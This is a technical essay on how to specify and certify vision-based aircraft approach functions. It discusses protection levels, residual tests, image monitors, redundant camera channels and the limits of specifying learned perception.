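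A computed covariance is especially vulnerable because its formula has no term for the actual error. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline 2 km from the runway, and the network places one of the two near corners 15 pixels inside the true edge. The runway now appears 30 pixels wide instead of 45. A solver that uses these two corners puts the aircraft 3 km away and 11 m to the side. If the network still outputs an uncertainty of 1 pixel per corner, the lateral standard deviation is 1.06 m and the protection level is 4.9 m. The output is misleading because the 11 m lateral error exceeds the protection level, yet the low covariance makes it look accurate.

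Bruvik and colleagues therefore add a second term to the protection level:

protection level = g · λ + K · σ

The K · σ term covers ordinary noise. In the other term, λ is the most the corners can disagree without the function's own consistency test detecting it, and g converts that disagreement into metres of position error for the worst possible faulty corner. The sum of the two terms bounds the position error, which a high covariance alone cannot do.

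It still depends on how often corners are faulty, and nobody has measured that. Satellite engineers have records of past faults, whereas Bruvik and colleagues had to assume a probability of 10⁻⁴ per corner. They also assumed that corners fail independently. When the function estimates orientation as well as position, four corners let it guard against only one faulty corner at a time.

### Confident errors in visual odometry

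Boniol and colleagues describe how an odometer can produce a wrong estimate with low covariance. Beside a large taxiing aircraft, it can misjudge its own motion, much as a train passenger feels their own train moving backwards when the train on the next track starts to move. If 100 of the odometer's tracked points are on the aircraft and 40 are on the ground, RANSAC may keep the 100, which agree with one another, and discard the 40 as wrong matches. The stated deviation then falls, because it generally shrinks as the number of agreeing points grows. The aircraft therefore causes the error and also lowers the covariance, which is the opposite of what the first premise requires.

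Several objects moving in the same direction, such as a line of baggage carts, can also have this effect. Such episodes are mostly brief, but Boniol and colleagues warn that they can destabilise the system. A function that finds runway corners doesn't have to deal with moving points, but a parallel runway poses a similar problem because its four corners fit together just as well as those of the correct one. In the 2021 flight tests, a parallel runway raised the stated uncertainty, but the danger is that a network could choose the wrong runway and state low uncertainty.

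In ONERA's third case, the error builds up more slowly. Position depends non-linearly on the image, and the odometer's approximations can make the error grow continuously while the covariance stays low. Suppose each metre of travel adds 1 cm of error to the right. After 1 km the error is 10 m, although no single step looks abnormal. If the software treats the 1,000 small errors as independent, it calculates a standard deviation of √1000 × 1 cm, or 0.32 m, and a protection level of 1.5 m. The approach function avoids this kind of drift if it computes each position from a fresh image.

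### Unfamiliar images

A network that predicts its own uncertainty might do better, because it can learn which images are difficult. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) tested this in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, using networks that estimate one number from a small image. Each network output an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time, and the researchers first adjusted the intervals so that they contained exactly 90% of the true values on validation images.

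In one task, the networks counted cells in synthetic microscope pictures. When the test pictures resembled the training pictures, their prediction intervals contained the true count almost exactly 90% of the time. The researchers then trained networks only on pictures with 50 to 150 cells and tested them on pictures with 1 to 200. Coverage fell to about 54% for a network with a Gaussian output, and to 59% for an ensemble of five such networks. On six sets of real medical, satellite and aerial images, none of the five standard methods reached 90% coverage.

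They also tested almost exactly what ONERA's requirement proposes, withholding the network's output whenever its predicted variance exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold so that 95% of validation images would pass. On the synthetic images, this improved coverage only marginally, because the network made errors on unfamiliar images without predicting noticeably higher variance.

A different score, which measures how far the network's internal features for an image are from those for the training images, worked much better on the cell images. Coverage rose from 54% to 89%, but the network answered for only 54% of the images. On heart ultrasound images, filtering with the same score withheld 29% of the answers and raised coverage only from 73% to 75%. The ultrasound result is worse for a landing function because it reduces availability and adds almost no protection.

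These were general-purpose networks working on images of 64 by 64 pixels, and images of runways vary less than medical images do. A test of 90% intervals also doesn't measure how often errors exceed an alert limit. Still, something similar to the cell experiment could plausibly happen on approach if a network trained on images taken within 30 m of the centreline were used at 60 m. The foggy approach at Charlotte suggests that runway networks can have the same problem.

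The first premise is therefore false as a general statement. It may be nearly true for particular causes, such as mild blur or a small, distant runway, if the training images included many examples of them. Withholding uncertain outputs is worth doing, but it can't meet the limit of 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ by itself. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* includes it as one of several families of monitors.

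### Replacing "any" with a list

Satellite navigation uses threat models, rather than the word "any", to define the faults a system must handle. Each model describes one kind of fault, its size and its likelihood. *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* requires the models together to cover all reasonable conditions in which the system might fail to protect the user. The chapter lists five GPS clock and orbit faults since 2008, the largest an orbit error of more than 400 m. Although these faults can be counted, the National Academies paper describes threat models as the most important need in developing WAAS and originally the most lacking.

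Vision has the beginnings of such a list. Boniol and colleagues cite CV-HAZOP, a checklist of more than 900 hazards for computer vision, but they note that it doesn't fully describe the changing environment of an autonomous vehicle. A developer would also need to know how often each hazard occurs. The permitted share of missed cases then follows from a formula that Roturier and colleagues give for ground equipment:

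permitted share missed = probability allotted to the cause / probability that the cause occurs

Suppose the developer allots half of the limit, 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, to glare that moves a corner far enough to cause a 10 m error. If such glare occurs on one approach in 10,000, the function may miss at most 1.65% of these cases. If it occurs on one approach in 1,000, the maximum falls to 0.17%. Only the other half of the limit is then left for ordinary noise, and this reduction raises K to 4.79 and lowers the threshold to 2.09 m.

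To measure that share, testers have to produce the glare many times with the true position known. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PASS* that public runway datasets consist mainly of single labelled images and lack the continuous sequences, controlled disturbances and independent error references that this work needs. Their simulator generates all three for complete approaches. It does not compute protection levels, and the accuracy of a miss rate measured in simulated glare depends on how realistic the simulation is.

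*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), on vehicle positioning in road tunnels, calls the computed figure a "candidate" bound rather than a protection level until there is evidence of coverage, of how often the system is wrongly declared safe, and of the time to alert. Most published bounds for camera positions are still candidates by this definition.

### The requirement rewritten

The time to alert has to be based on the aircraft's motion. Satellite systems allow six seconds for approaches with a horizontal alert limit of 40 m. An aircraft flying at 35 m/s that turns 3° to follow a false position moves sideways by 1.8 m each second. After six seconds it would be 11 m off course, which is too far for the approach function. After two seconds it would be 3.7 m off. The requirement should also limit the total time in error over a longer period, because otherwise an error could last 1.9 seconds, disappear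 for one output and return without violating the requirement.

ONERA's sentence then becomes five requirements. They replace the approach function's earlier requirements on misleading outputs and availability, and add to its rule on the validity flag. The two-second figure and the limit on interruptions are illustrative.

1. *Protection level.* With each output, the function shall supply a lateral protection level in metres, separate from the covariance matrix.
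2. *Flag.* The function shall flag an output as "not usable" whenever its protection level exceeds 10 m.
3. *Integrity.* Within the operating conditions, on runways at least 45 m wide, usable outputs shall not have lateral errors above their protection levels for a total of more than 2 seconds in any 10 seconds. The probability that an approach violates this shall be at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ under sunny skies, and at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ under overcast skies.
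4. *Causes.* The developer shall list the known causes of lateral errors above 10 m, how often each occurs, and the share of cases in which the function still flags the output as usable. The resulting probabilities, added to that of ordinary noise, shall not exceed the integrity limit.
5. *Availability.* On at least 99% of approaches within the operating conditions, the function shall flag at least 95% of the 2,400 outputs as usable, with no more than two interruptions.

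The integrity requirement already covers misleading outputs. A usable output has a protection level of at most 10 m, so any error above 10 m also exceeds the protection level. The word "covariance" now appears only to distinguish the two outputs. The developer may calculate the protection level from the stated uncertainty, the agreement among the runway corners, another sensor, or a combination of these.

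The limit applies only within the operating conditions, and the function may be unable to detect when they no longer hold. If visibility drops from 9 km to 6 km, nothing in these requirements forces the protection level to rise. The crew or another system has to monitor the visibility and stop using the function.

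## Checking outputs by means other than the stated uncertainty

A network can place a runway corner 15 pixels from its true position and still output an uncertainty of 1 pixel. The covariance matrix does not reveal such an error, so a check has to use other information. The software can test whether the four corners fit a runway of the surveyed size, whether the image resembles the training images, and whether the estimated position agrees with other instruments or cameras.

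### The residual test

Satellite navigation receivers measure their distance to more satellites than they need and check whether the measurements agree. This check is called Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM). In 2025, Valentin and colleagues adapted it to runway corners as a five-step test.

1. The solver finds the position and orientation that best fit the four predicted corners, giving more weight to corners with a lower stated uncertainty.
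2. The software projects the surveyed corners back into the image, where a camera with that position and orientation would show them.
3. It subtracts the projected corners from the predicted ones. Four corners with two coordinates each give eight differences, the residuals.
4. It divides each residual by its stated standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up.
5. It rejects the output if the sum is above a limit.

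If the stated uncertainties are correct, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, because the four corners supply eight measurements and the fit has six unknowns. The probability that correct corners give a sum above *t* is then e^(−t/2), so a false alarm rate of 10⁻⁴ requires a limit of 18.4.

Over 2,400 independent checks, that rate produces an average of 0.24 false alarms per approach. Reducing that average to 10⁻³ requires a rate of 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ per check and a limit near 29.4. If an alarm only withholds one output, a limit of 18.4 is acceptable, because the availability requirement allows two interruptions and three or more false alarms would occur on about 1 approach in 500. If an alarm makes the crew abandon the landing, the engineer needs the higher limit, even though the test will then miss more faults.

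Anyone implementing the test should follow the paper's text rather than its printed algorithm. The algorithm computes the chi-squared density at the observed sum and rejects the output if the density is above a threshold. With two degrees of freedom, the density decreases from its peak at zero. A sum of 0.5, which indicates a good fit, has a density of 0.39, while a sum of 40, which indicates a very poor fit, has a density of 10⁻⁹. The printed rule therefore rejects good outputs and accepts bad ones. The text correctly describes rejecting sums above a limit, as does the follow-up by Bruvik and colleagues. Reversing the algorithm's comparison would not fully fix it, because with more than two degrees of freedom the density is also low near zero, and the rule would reject corners for fitting too well. A requirement should instead use the tail probability, which is the chance that correct corners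 would give a sum at least as large as the observed one.

The test depends on the stated uncertainties it supplements. If the true standard deviations are 20% larger than stated, a limit of 18.4 produces four false alarms per approach instead of 0.24. Overstated uncertainties shrink the sum and hide faults. Valentin and colleagues recommend slight overstatement to keep the test sensitive, but by their own explanation of the test, overstatement makes it less sensitive.

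### Which errors leave a residual

Valentin and colleagues describe a case in which the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. To see whether the test would catch such mistakes, they computed the sum for their validation images twice, once with the network's predictions and once with the far end misplaced by 184 m. The sums from the network's predictions closely followed the chi-squared curve, and the sums for the misplaced runways were clearly separate. The paper shows this in a plot but gives no detection rate.

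This result does not hold at every distance. For an aircraft 2 km from a runway 3 km long, on a 3° approach with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the same mistake moves the far corners by 1.6 pixels vertically and 0.3 pixels sideways. With stated uncertainties of 1 pixel, this adds at most 5.4 to the sum, even if the fit absorbs none of the error. A requirement that specifies a fault the test must catch must therefore also specify the distance and the runway length.

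The fit absorbs much more when it also has to estimate orientation. The table shows the sum and the sideways position error for several faults at the same distance, on a runway 45 m wide and without random noise. If another instrument supplies the orientation, the fit has only three unknowns, so the test has five degrees of freedom and the limit for 10⁻³ false alarms per approach rises from 29.4 to 37.8.

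| Corner error | Orientation estimated | Orientation supplied |
|---|---|---|
| One near corner 15 pixels inward | Sum 4, error 22 m: accepted | Sum 81, error 7 m: rejected |
| All corners 5 pixels left | Sum 0, no position error: accepted | Sum 15.5, error 6 m: accepted |
| Near corners 10 pixels left, far corners 4 | Sum 0, error 10 m: accepted | Sum 0, error 10 m: accepted |
| Corners of an identical runway 200 m to the side | Sum 0, error 200 m: accepted | Sum 0, error 200 m: accepted |

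When the solver also estimates orientation, it fits the misplaced near corner by turning the camera 0.2° and moving it back almost 1 km. The remaining sum of 4 is unremarkable, since about one correct image in eight gives a larger sum. If orientation comes from an external source, the solver can't turn the camera to fit the error, and the test catches the fault easily.

A geometric check cannot catch the errors in the last two rows. If the near corners are 10 pixels too far left and the far corners 4 pixels too far left, they match exactly what the camera would record from 10 m to the right. The corners of the wrong runway are also fully consistent with each other. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect the fault if they are perfectly correlated.

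More points help against isolated faults. In simulations by Bruvik and colleagues at 1 km, going from 4 points to 30 along the runway edges reduced the protection level along the approach from over 400 m to under 26 m. But they assumed that points fail independently. A network that mistakes the edge of a taxiway for the edge of the runway would misplace every point on that edge.

Their method also gives the share of faults that the test may miss. Suppose that half of the approach function's integrity limit, 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, goes to corner faults, and that one of the four corners is faulty on 4 approaches in 10,000. The test may then miss 0.4% of the faults. The fault rate is an assumption, and its unit matters a great deal. If the same 4 in 10,000 applied to each image, there would be about one faulty corner on every approach. The requirement is:

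- *Residual test.* For each image, the function shall compute the probability that correct corners would give a residual sum at least as large as the observed one, and flag the output as "not usable" if this is below 4.2 × 10⁻⁷. When one corner is wrong by enough to push the lateral error above the protection level, the test shall reject at least 99.6% of outputs in each distance band.

### Filters for unfamiliar images

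A filter can reject an image because it differs from the network's training images, whether or not the corners fit together. Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) that EASA asks in its guidance for monitoring of a network's inputs, outputs and internal representation of the scene. In 2020, Boniol and colleagues thought it was difficult to tell from the usual evaluations whether such filters were good enough for safe operation.

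An experiment in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* gives some evidence for runways. The researchers trained a small detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or drew a box that overlapped the true one by less than 70% of their combined area. They then added three monitors:

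- **Operating conditions.** This monitor compares the aircraft's position and orientation, taken from other sensors, with the approach cone.
- **Image properties.** This one measures brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the number of edges. It rejects an image if any value is extreme compared with the training images.
- **Internal features.** This one records the range of the network's internal values during correct detections in training and rejects detections outside it.

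| Monitors in use | Wrong and accepted | Correct but rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% of images | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal features | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the three monitors rejected 48% of the images the detector got wrong, but also 39% of those it got right. The detector was wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, compared with 20.2% without monitors. The comparison is a little unfair to the operating-conditions monitor, because the test set included images from outside the approach cone, which it should reject even when the detector gets them right. Still, the paper concludes that availability is too low for safety-critical use.

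The researchers also corrupted the test images and ran the two monitors that don't rely on aircraft position. In the thickest artificial fog, the monitors cut the share of images with wrong outputs that were accepted from 29.3% to 0.9%, but they accepted only about 4% of all images. Under medium frosted blur, they rejected 29% of the images with wrong outputs. Monitors that catch most errors under one kind of degradation may therefore miss most of them under another.

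In their 2026 study of a landing network, Valentin and colleagues split the network's internal values into 512 recurring patterns. They treated a pattern as related to the task if it behaved similarly across images from two simulators and two satellite sources, and as style, such as haze or colour, if it did not. A monitor that used 34 of the patterns reached an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial dataset. AUROC is the probability that the monitor ranks a randomly chosen bad image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one.

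A requirement needs a detection rate at a stated false alarm rate, which the 0.96 figure does not give directly. If the scores for good and bad images follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with that figure catches about 80% of bad images when it rejects 5% of good ones, but only 27% when it rejects one good image in a thousand. The availability requirement allows a 5% loss from all causes combined, so the monitor alone cannot use the full 5%.

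Paul and colleagues put an input filter in front of each network in their runway alignment system, and they list the definition of the "off-nominal" images it should remove as an open question. A tester cannot check the filter without a definition, but an engineer can avoid this problem by naming sets of images instead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls for monitors that detect slow shifts in the data as well as sudden ones. For example, dirt may build up on a lens over weeks without making any single image look extreme.

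- *Image filter.* The function shall flag as "not usable" at least 99% of images in each named test set (fog, overexposure, frosted lens, night), and at most 1% of images within the operating conditions. It shall also report a change in average image properties over the last 50 approaches that exceeds a stated limit.

The percentages are illustrative. This requirement does not address errors the network makes on clear, ordinary images. As Paul and colleagues point out, a single channel has no information to recognise such an error, so the check has to come from outside that channel.

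### Comparison with other instruments

A satellite receiver can expose a parallel-runway error immediately, because its position would differ from the camera's by the distance between the runways. For smaller errors, the result depends on the receiver's accuracy. If the two instruments err independently, the difference between their sideways positions has a standard deviation of

√(σ_camera² + σ_satellite²)

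and it exceeds 3.29 times that value in one comparison in a thousand when both work properly. With a camera at 2 m and a corrected satellite receiver at 1 m, the limit is 7.4 m. A camera error of 10 m would then trigger the check in over 99% of cases. With a less accurate receiver at 5 m, the limit rises to 17.7 m and the check catches the same error about 6% of the time.

This check is unavailable when the satellite signal is lost. The paper on the landing simulator *PASS* presents cameras and inertial sensors as a promising way to find the aircraft's position on approach, particularly when satellite signals are lost, degraded or unreliable. If a manufacturer sells the camera function as a backup for satellite navigation, its safety case cannot rely on a comparison with satellite navigation. Also, when the software compares only two instruments and they disagree, it cannot determine which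 is wrong and has to withhold both outputs or fall back on a third instrument.

Boniol and colleagues list comparison with an inertial unit among the possible run-time checks for visual odometry. Inertial units measure acceleration and rotation and need no outside signal. The comparison works well against sudden errors. If the camera-based position estimate jumps 11 m sideways between two outputs 50 milliseconds apart, the implied speed is 220 m/s, and the inertial unit will not have measured the acceleration needed to reach it.

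Slow errors are much harder to detect with an inertial unit. An acceleration error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, grows into a position error of 0.5 m after 10 seconds and 18 m after a minute, so the unit is a good reference over a few seconds but a poor one over a whole approach. It also cannot detect a constant error. If the network selects the wrong runway at 4.8 km and keeps tracking it, the camera's positions are all 200 m off, but the movement between them still agrees with the inertial unit.

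Navigation systems usually combine all these instruments into one position, and *IM-GIV* (2024) derives error bounds that account for sensor faults when satellite, inertial and camera measurements are combined. The combined position is a poor reference for checking the camera because it depends partly on the camera. If the camera and the satellite receiver have equal weight, a 10 m camera error moves the combined position by 5 m, so the comparison shows only 5 m of the error. The requirement therefore has to specify a reference that doesn't use the camera.

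- *Comparison.* When a satellite position computed without camera data is available, the function shall flag its output as "not usable" if the two lateral positions differ by more than 3.29 times their combined standard deviation. When none is available, the function shall report that this check is not running.

### Three channels and a disagreement rule

The GE runway alignment system compares the outputs of its cameras with one another. Paul and colleagues require the flight management system to announce a failure if the values from all three channels disagree for 10 cycles in a row. They chose three channels as a simple example of how a system could catch a network's errors during operation.

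The wording does not define "disagree". One reading of the rule gives these results for a tolerance of 1 m and an aircraft exactly on the centreline.

| Channel A | Channel B | Channel C | Result after 10 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.3 m | 8 m | No announcement: A and B agree |
| 0.2 m | 5 m | 9 m | Announcement |
| 0.2 m | 8.0 m | 8.3 m | No announcement, although B and C are wrong |
| 8.0 m | 8.2 m | 8.4 m | No announcement, although all three are wrong |

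In the top row, the silence is reasonable if the system ignores channel C, but no requirement specifies that it should. Each channel also outputs an angle, and the rule doesn't specify whether the channels must disagree on both quantities or just one. Ten cycles last half a second at 20 outputs per second and ten seconds at one output per second. If two channels agree on every tenth cycle, the count restarts each time and the system never announces anything.

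The rule also requires only an announcement. Paul and colleagues consider one version of the system in which a human can override the autopilot and another with no human. Without a human, some other part of the aircraft has to act on the announcement, and a requirement has to name that part and say what it must do.

For an approach function with three cameras, the rule could read:

- *Channels.* If any two channels differ in lateral position by more than 5 m for a total of more than 2 seconds in any 10 seconds, the function shall flag its output as "not usable" until all three have agreed within 5 m for 5 seconds. The autopilot shall stop following the function's output within 1 second of the flag.

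This version covers the top three rows of the table but not the bottom row. It somewhat reduces availability, because one bad camera is enough to stop the function.

### When similar networks err alike

Three cameras at the nose and wings give good protection against a dirty lens or a broken cable, but much less against low sun, worn markings or a kind of runway missing from the training data, since these affect all three images. Paul and colleagues' report describes a single network trained only on images from the camera on the right wing. Using it in every channel would require correcting for the positions of the other two cameras, and all three copies would share every gap in that training.

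Suppose each channel gives a seriously wrong position on 1 approach in 10,000. If the errors are independent, at least two channels are wrong together on about 3 approaches in 100 million. If 10% of the errors affect all three channels, simultaneous errors occur on 1 approach in 100,000, over 300 times as often. Meeting the limit of 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per approach requires that at most 3.3% of the errors affect all three channels.

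Experience with conventional software makes such a low fraction doubtful. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in the 1986 experiment with separately written programs, a few categories of mistake accounted for most of the simultaneous failures. It attributes shared mistakes to gaps in a common specification and to programmers' similar training. For a network, the training images largely serve as the specification, so two networks trained on the same mislabelled runway will probably both learn the mistake. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) adds that independent developers make similar mistakes because some problems are inherently hard. A runway eight pixels wide in haze, for example, is hard for any network.

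*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends making channels differ in their design, training data or random starting values. Different starting values are the easiest to arrange and probably the weakest option. In the cell-counting experiment by Gustafsson and colleagues, an ensemble of five networks did only slightly better on unfamiliar images than a single network. Different training data should help more, if the data come from different airports and cameras. An instrument that works on another physical principle is better still. For example, low sun has no effect on a satellite receiver.

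A developer has to measure how much the channels' errors overlap, because published figures transfer poorly. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) limits its conclusions about correlated failures to the datasets and models it tested. The measurement should count cases where the channels make the same error separately from cases where they are merely wrong at the same time. Comparing the channels catches the errors when one is 8 m too far left and the other 8 m too far right, but not when both are 8 m too far left.

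- *Common errors.* When one channel's lateral error exceeds its protection level, the probability that another channel has an error within 5 m of it in the same direction shall be at most 3%. The developer shall show this separately for low sun, haze, worn markings and parallel runways.

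## When correct behaviour cannot be fully specified

The requirement on common errors names low sun, haze, worn markings and parallel runways. Sooner or later an airport will present the function with something that is on nobody's list, such as fresh tar across the centreline. Sceptics can turn this into a general argument:

1. Certification requires complete requirements.
2. Nobody can completely specify perception.
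3. Therefore nobody can certify perception.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines the car industry's main safety standard for electronics, which assumes that every component has a full specification against which engineers can verify each step of development. The paper notes that aerospace makes the same assumption, and discusses the objection that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable". *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that engineers can't fully verify what they can't fully specify, so tests of perception in cars are in general incomplete.

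Boniol and colleagues think vision software can meet DO-178C's objective on requirements, but they call complete specification of learned perception "almost impossible". Whether these statements conflict depends on what has to be complete.

### Four kinds of incompleteness

| What may resist specification | Relative position | "Is there an obstacle?" |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer for a given image | Measurable | Sometimes disputed |
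| The set of images that can occur | Open-ended | Open-ended |
| The mapping from image to answer | Nobody can write it down | Nobody can write it down |
| The ways of failing | Open-ended | Open-ended |

Relative position has a right answer for every image, because a satellite receiver can measure where the aircraft was when the camera took it. There may not always be a right answer to whether something is an obstacle. A person on the runway is an obstacle, but competent people could disagree about a plastic bag, a hare or a ridge of snow. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) cites evidence that rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", and that a definition also needs examples.

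This uncertainty carries over to the labels. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and matched their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. If obstacle labels were that unreliable, and the mistakes were independent, even a perfect yes-or-no detector would agree with only about 89% of them, so a requirement of 95% agreement would be impossible to meet.

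An engineer can often replace the category with a measurement. "Any object more than 10 cm high within 25 m of the centreline" is a definite criterion, but it includes the runway's own edge lights and omits a flat strip of metal that could cut a tyre.

The two statements by Boniol and colleagues concern different rows of the table. DO-178C's high-level requirements state what the software must do. The "almost impossible" specification is the mapping, which would have to give the answer for every possible image. Salay and colleagues make the same distinction: high-level requirements can be complete, although abstract, but a training set used as a specification cannot. Their example of a complete requirement, "identify pedestrians", is weak because the right answer is open to dispute. Position is a better example because, for every image within the operating conditions, the approach function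 must either keep its error within a limit or withhold the output. Every image therefore has an acceptable outcome, although nobody has written the rule for reaching it.

The sceptic therefore uses "complete" in two senses. This weakens the argument but doesn't fully answer it, because the set of images and the ways of failing are still open-ended. DO-178C also expects complete low-level requirements, which a network doesn't have in the usual form.

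### Limiting the error

A requirement can limit the output error and leave the mapping open, as the approach function's requirements do. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, give this idea a mathematical form. Their contract is a function M that assigns to each true state *x* of the aircraft the set of estimates that the perception software may output there. It has to meet two conditions:

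- **Conformance.** For every state *x* and every environment *e* in the stated ranges, the actual output o(x, e) lies in M(x).
- **Correctness.** The aircraft lands safely whenever its controller receives estimates from M(x), whichever ones they are.

The first condition can be tested on images. The second requires a proof about the aircraft and its controller, without images. A wider M(x) makes it easier for the software to conform but makes the proof more likely to fail.

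Li and colleagues applied the method to a landing system that guides an aircraft from 2,300 m down a 3° path. Their algorithm fits M to sampled data, attempts the proof, and narrows the range of environments until the proof succeeds or it finds a counterexample. It identified a low sun as a condition that could make the landing unsafe.

In practice, conformance is a measured fraction and not a certainty. To know that fraction to within ε, with a probability δ of being wrong, the method needs

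n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, that is about 34,500. But if 1% of outputs fall outside M(x), an approach with 2,400 outputs contains 24 of them on average, and the proof of safety doesn't cover any of those. The samples must also come from the conditions that the aircraft will meet, so an error limit is only as good as the description of those conditions.

### Writing an operational design domain

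Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, write an operational design domain for runway detection in three steps. They first set ranges for the aircraft's position and orientation. They then add restrictions that simplify the task, such as requiring the runway to have a "piano", the row of stripes at its threshold. Finally, they translate the conditions into image properties. Mist, for example, becomes a range of contrast and brightness. They concede that a full list of weather, terrain and infrastructure "could be infinite", so the designer has to choose a manageable subset.

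*LARD 2.0*, which has several of the same authors, revised the ranges because the earlier ones had produced unrealistic landings.

| | Cappi and colleagues | *LARD 2.0* |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.15 to 5.6 km from the aiming point | 0.28 to 6 km from the threshold |
| Sideways angle | up to 4° | up to 3° |
| Descent angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Yaw | up to 10° | up to 24°, or 18.5° in the last 2.5 km |
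| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to 5° |
| Roll | up to 10° | up to 30°, falling to 10° in the last 2.5 km |

The second domain includes an aircraft pointing 15° into a crosswind, which the first excluded. Restricting the domain can also exclude most commercial traffic. According to *LARD 2.0*, the first LARD dataset covered only airports with a single runway, while airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial traffic.

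Even numerical limits can be ambiguous near the boundary. At 280 m from the threshold, a sideways angle of 3° is an offset of only 15 m, and an error of 3 m in the runway's surveyed position changes the angle by 0.6°. The same camera position can therefore be inside the domain according to one map and outside it according to another. *LARD 2.0* handles such cases by labelling them separately, in a near-boundary band, and the approach function needs such a band too. The function's operating conditions also allow an aircraft to be 60 m to the side at 0.6 km, where the *LARD 2.0* cone extends only 31 m, so a developer who used that dataset alone would have no images from part of the required range.

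Kaakai and Adibhatla (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, would define the domain by the data the function can encounter, whereas the car industry uses driving scenarios. This helps the developer, but pilots and dispatchers need conditions they can check. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points out that the two descriptions don't always match. A dark runway on wet ground may have less contrast in 10 km visibility than a pale one on grass in 7 km, although only the second case is below the approach function's 8 km minimum.

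Restricting the domain also means having to detect when the aircraft has left it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that a detector that uses machine learning will make mistakes too. It adds that in an open world, new kinds of object appear even within the domain. For example, the system may encounter fresh tar even when the light is good and visibility is 8 km.

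### Specifying by examples

A dataset can stand in for the missing rule. It consists of pairs (Xᵢ, Yᵢ), each an image and its correct output, and Boniol and colleagues note that it has to convey both which images occur and what the function should output for them. No dataset comes close to covering every possible image. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues calculate in *CV-HAZOP* that a greyscale camera with 640 by 480 pixels can produce about 10⁷³⁹⁸¹¹ different images, while *LARD 2.0* has about 110,000.

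The National Academies explain that safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input between two training examples should produce an output between theirs. This is often reasonable for position. With examples from 10 m left and 10 m right of the centreline, a view from 5 m right should give about 5 m right. But if an aircraft is halfway between two parallel runways 200 m apart, it is 100 m to the right of one and 100 m to the left of the other, and averaging these two correct answers would wrongly place it on a centreline. The image can also change abruptly. The camera may see the runway clearly when the sun is to either side of it, but see almost nothing when the sun is directly behind it.

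A model can also learn unintended patterns from its examples. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. If the examples are the specification, their errors become requirements, so a runway corner labelled 3 m from its true position requires the model to place it 3 m off. *LARD 2.0* started from an open database of the world's runway corners and found errors of typically a few metres, sometimes more after repainting.

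Written requirements on the training data can reduce these problems. But examples are more useful as a supplement to an error limit. Each example is then a named approach, with known true positions, that every new version of the function must handle.

### Partial properties

Engineers who can't specify the whole mapping can still specify some properties it must have. Salay and colleagues suggest that if every pedestrian is under 9 feet tall, a detector can discard anything taller. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) describe properties that link two images. Some changes to an image should not affect the output, so adding a little noise should not change a car's label. Other changes should alter the output by a known amount. For example, if an object moves across the image, the box around it should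 move equally far.

For the approach function, such a property could read:

- *Small movement.* For pairs of simulated images within 1 km of the threshold that differ only by a sideways camera movement of up to 5 m, the reported lateral position shall change by the same amount, to within 1.5 m, in at least 99% of pairs.

The test is easy to run because the tester needs to know only the movement, not the aircraft's true position. However, a function that always places the aircraft 12 m too far right would pass. A mirror-image test would catch this error, because the reported position should change sign when the tester flips the image. A collection of such properties can exclude many bad functions without establishing that the remaining ones are accurate.

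Satisfying a property does not always make a detector's output better. Hu and colleagues added noise too faint for people to see to a street scene and ran YOLO v4, a widely used object detector, on both versions. With the noise, the detector mistook a sign for a traffic light, but it also found a car that it had missed in the original. Both changes violate a requirement that noise leave the set of detections unchanged, even though the second corrected a mistake.

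Some changes are also hard to express as a transformation of the image. Hu and colleagues give the example of a change in a pedestrian's clothes, and repainted runway markings pose the same problem. Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend partial specifications but find it hard to define when one is sufficient. They rely on checks during operation to cover what the specification leaves out.

### Human performance as a reference

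In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), Hu and colleagues used an experiment to determine how much noise or frost a function should tolerate. Their rule is that if a change in an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the software's either.

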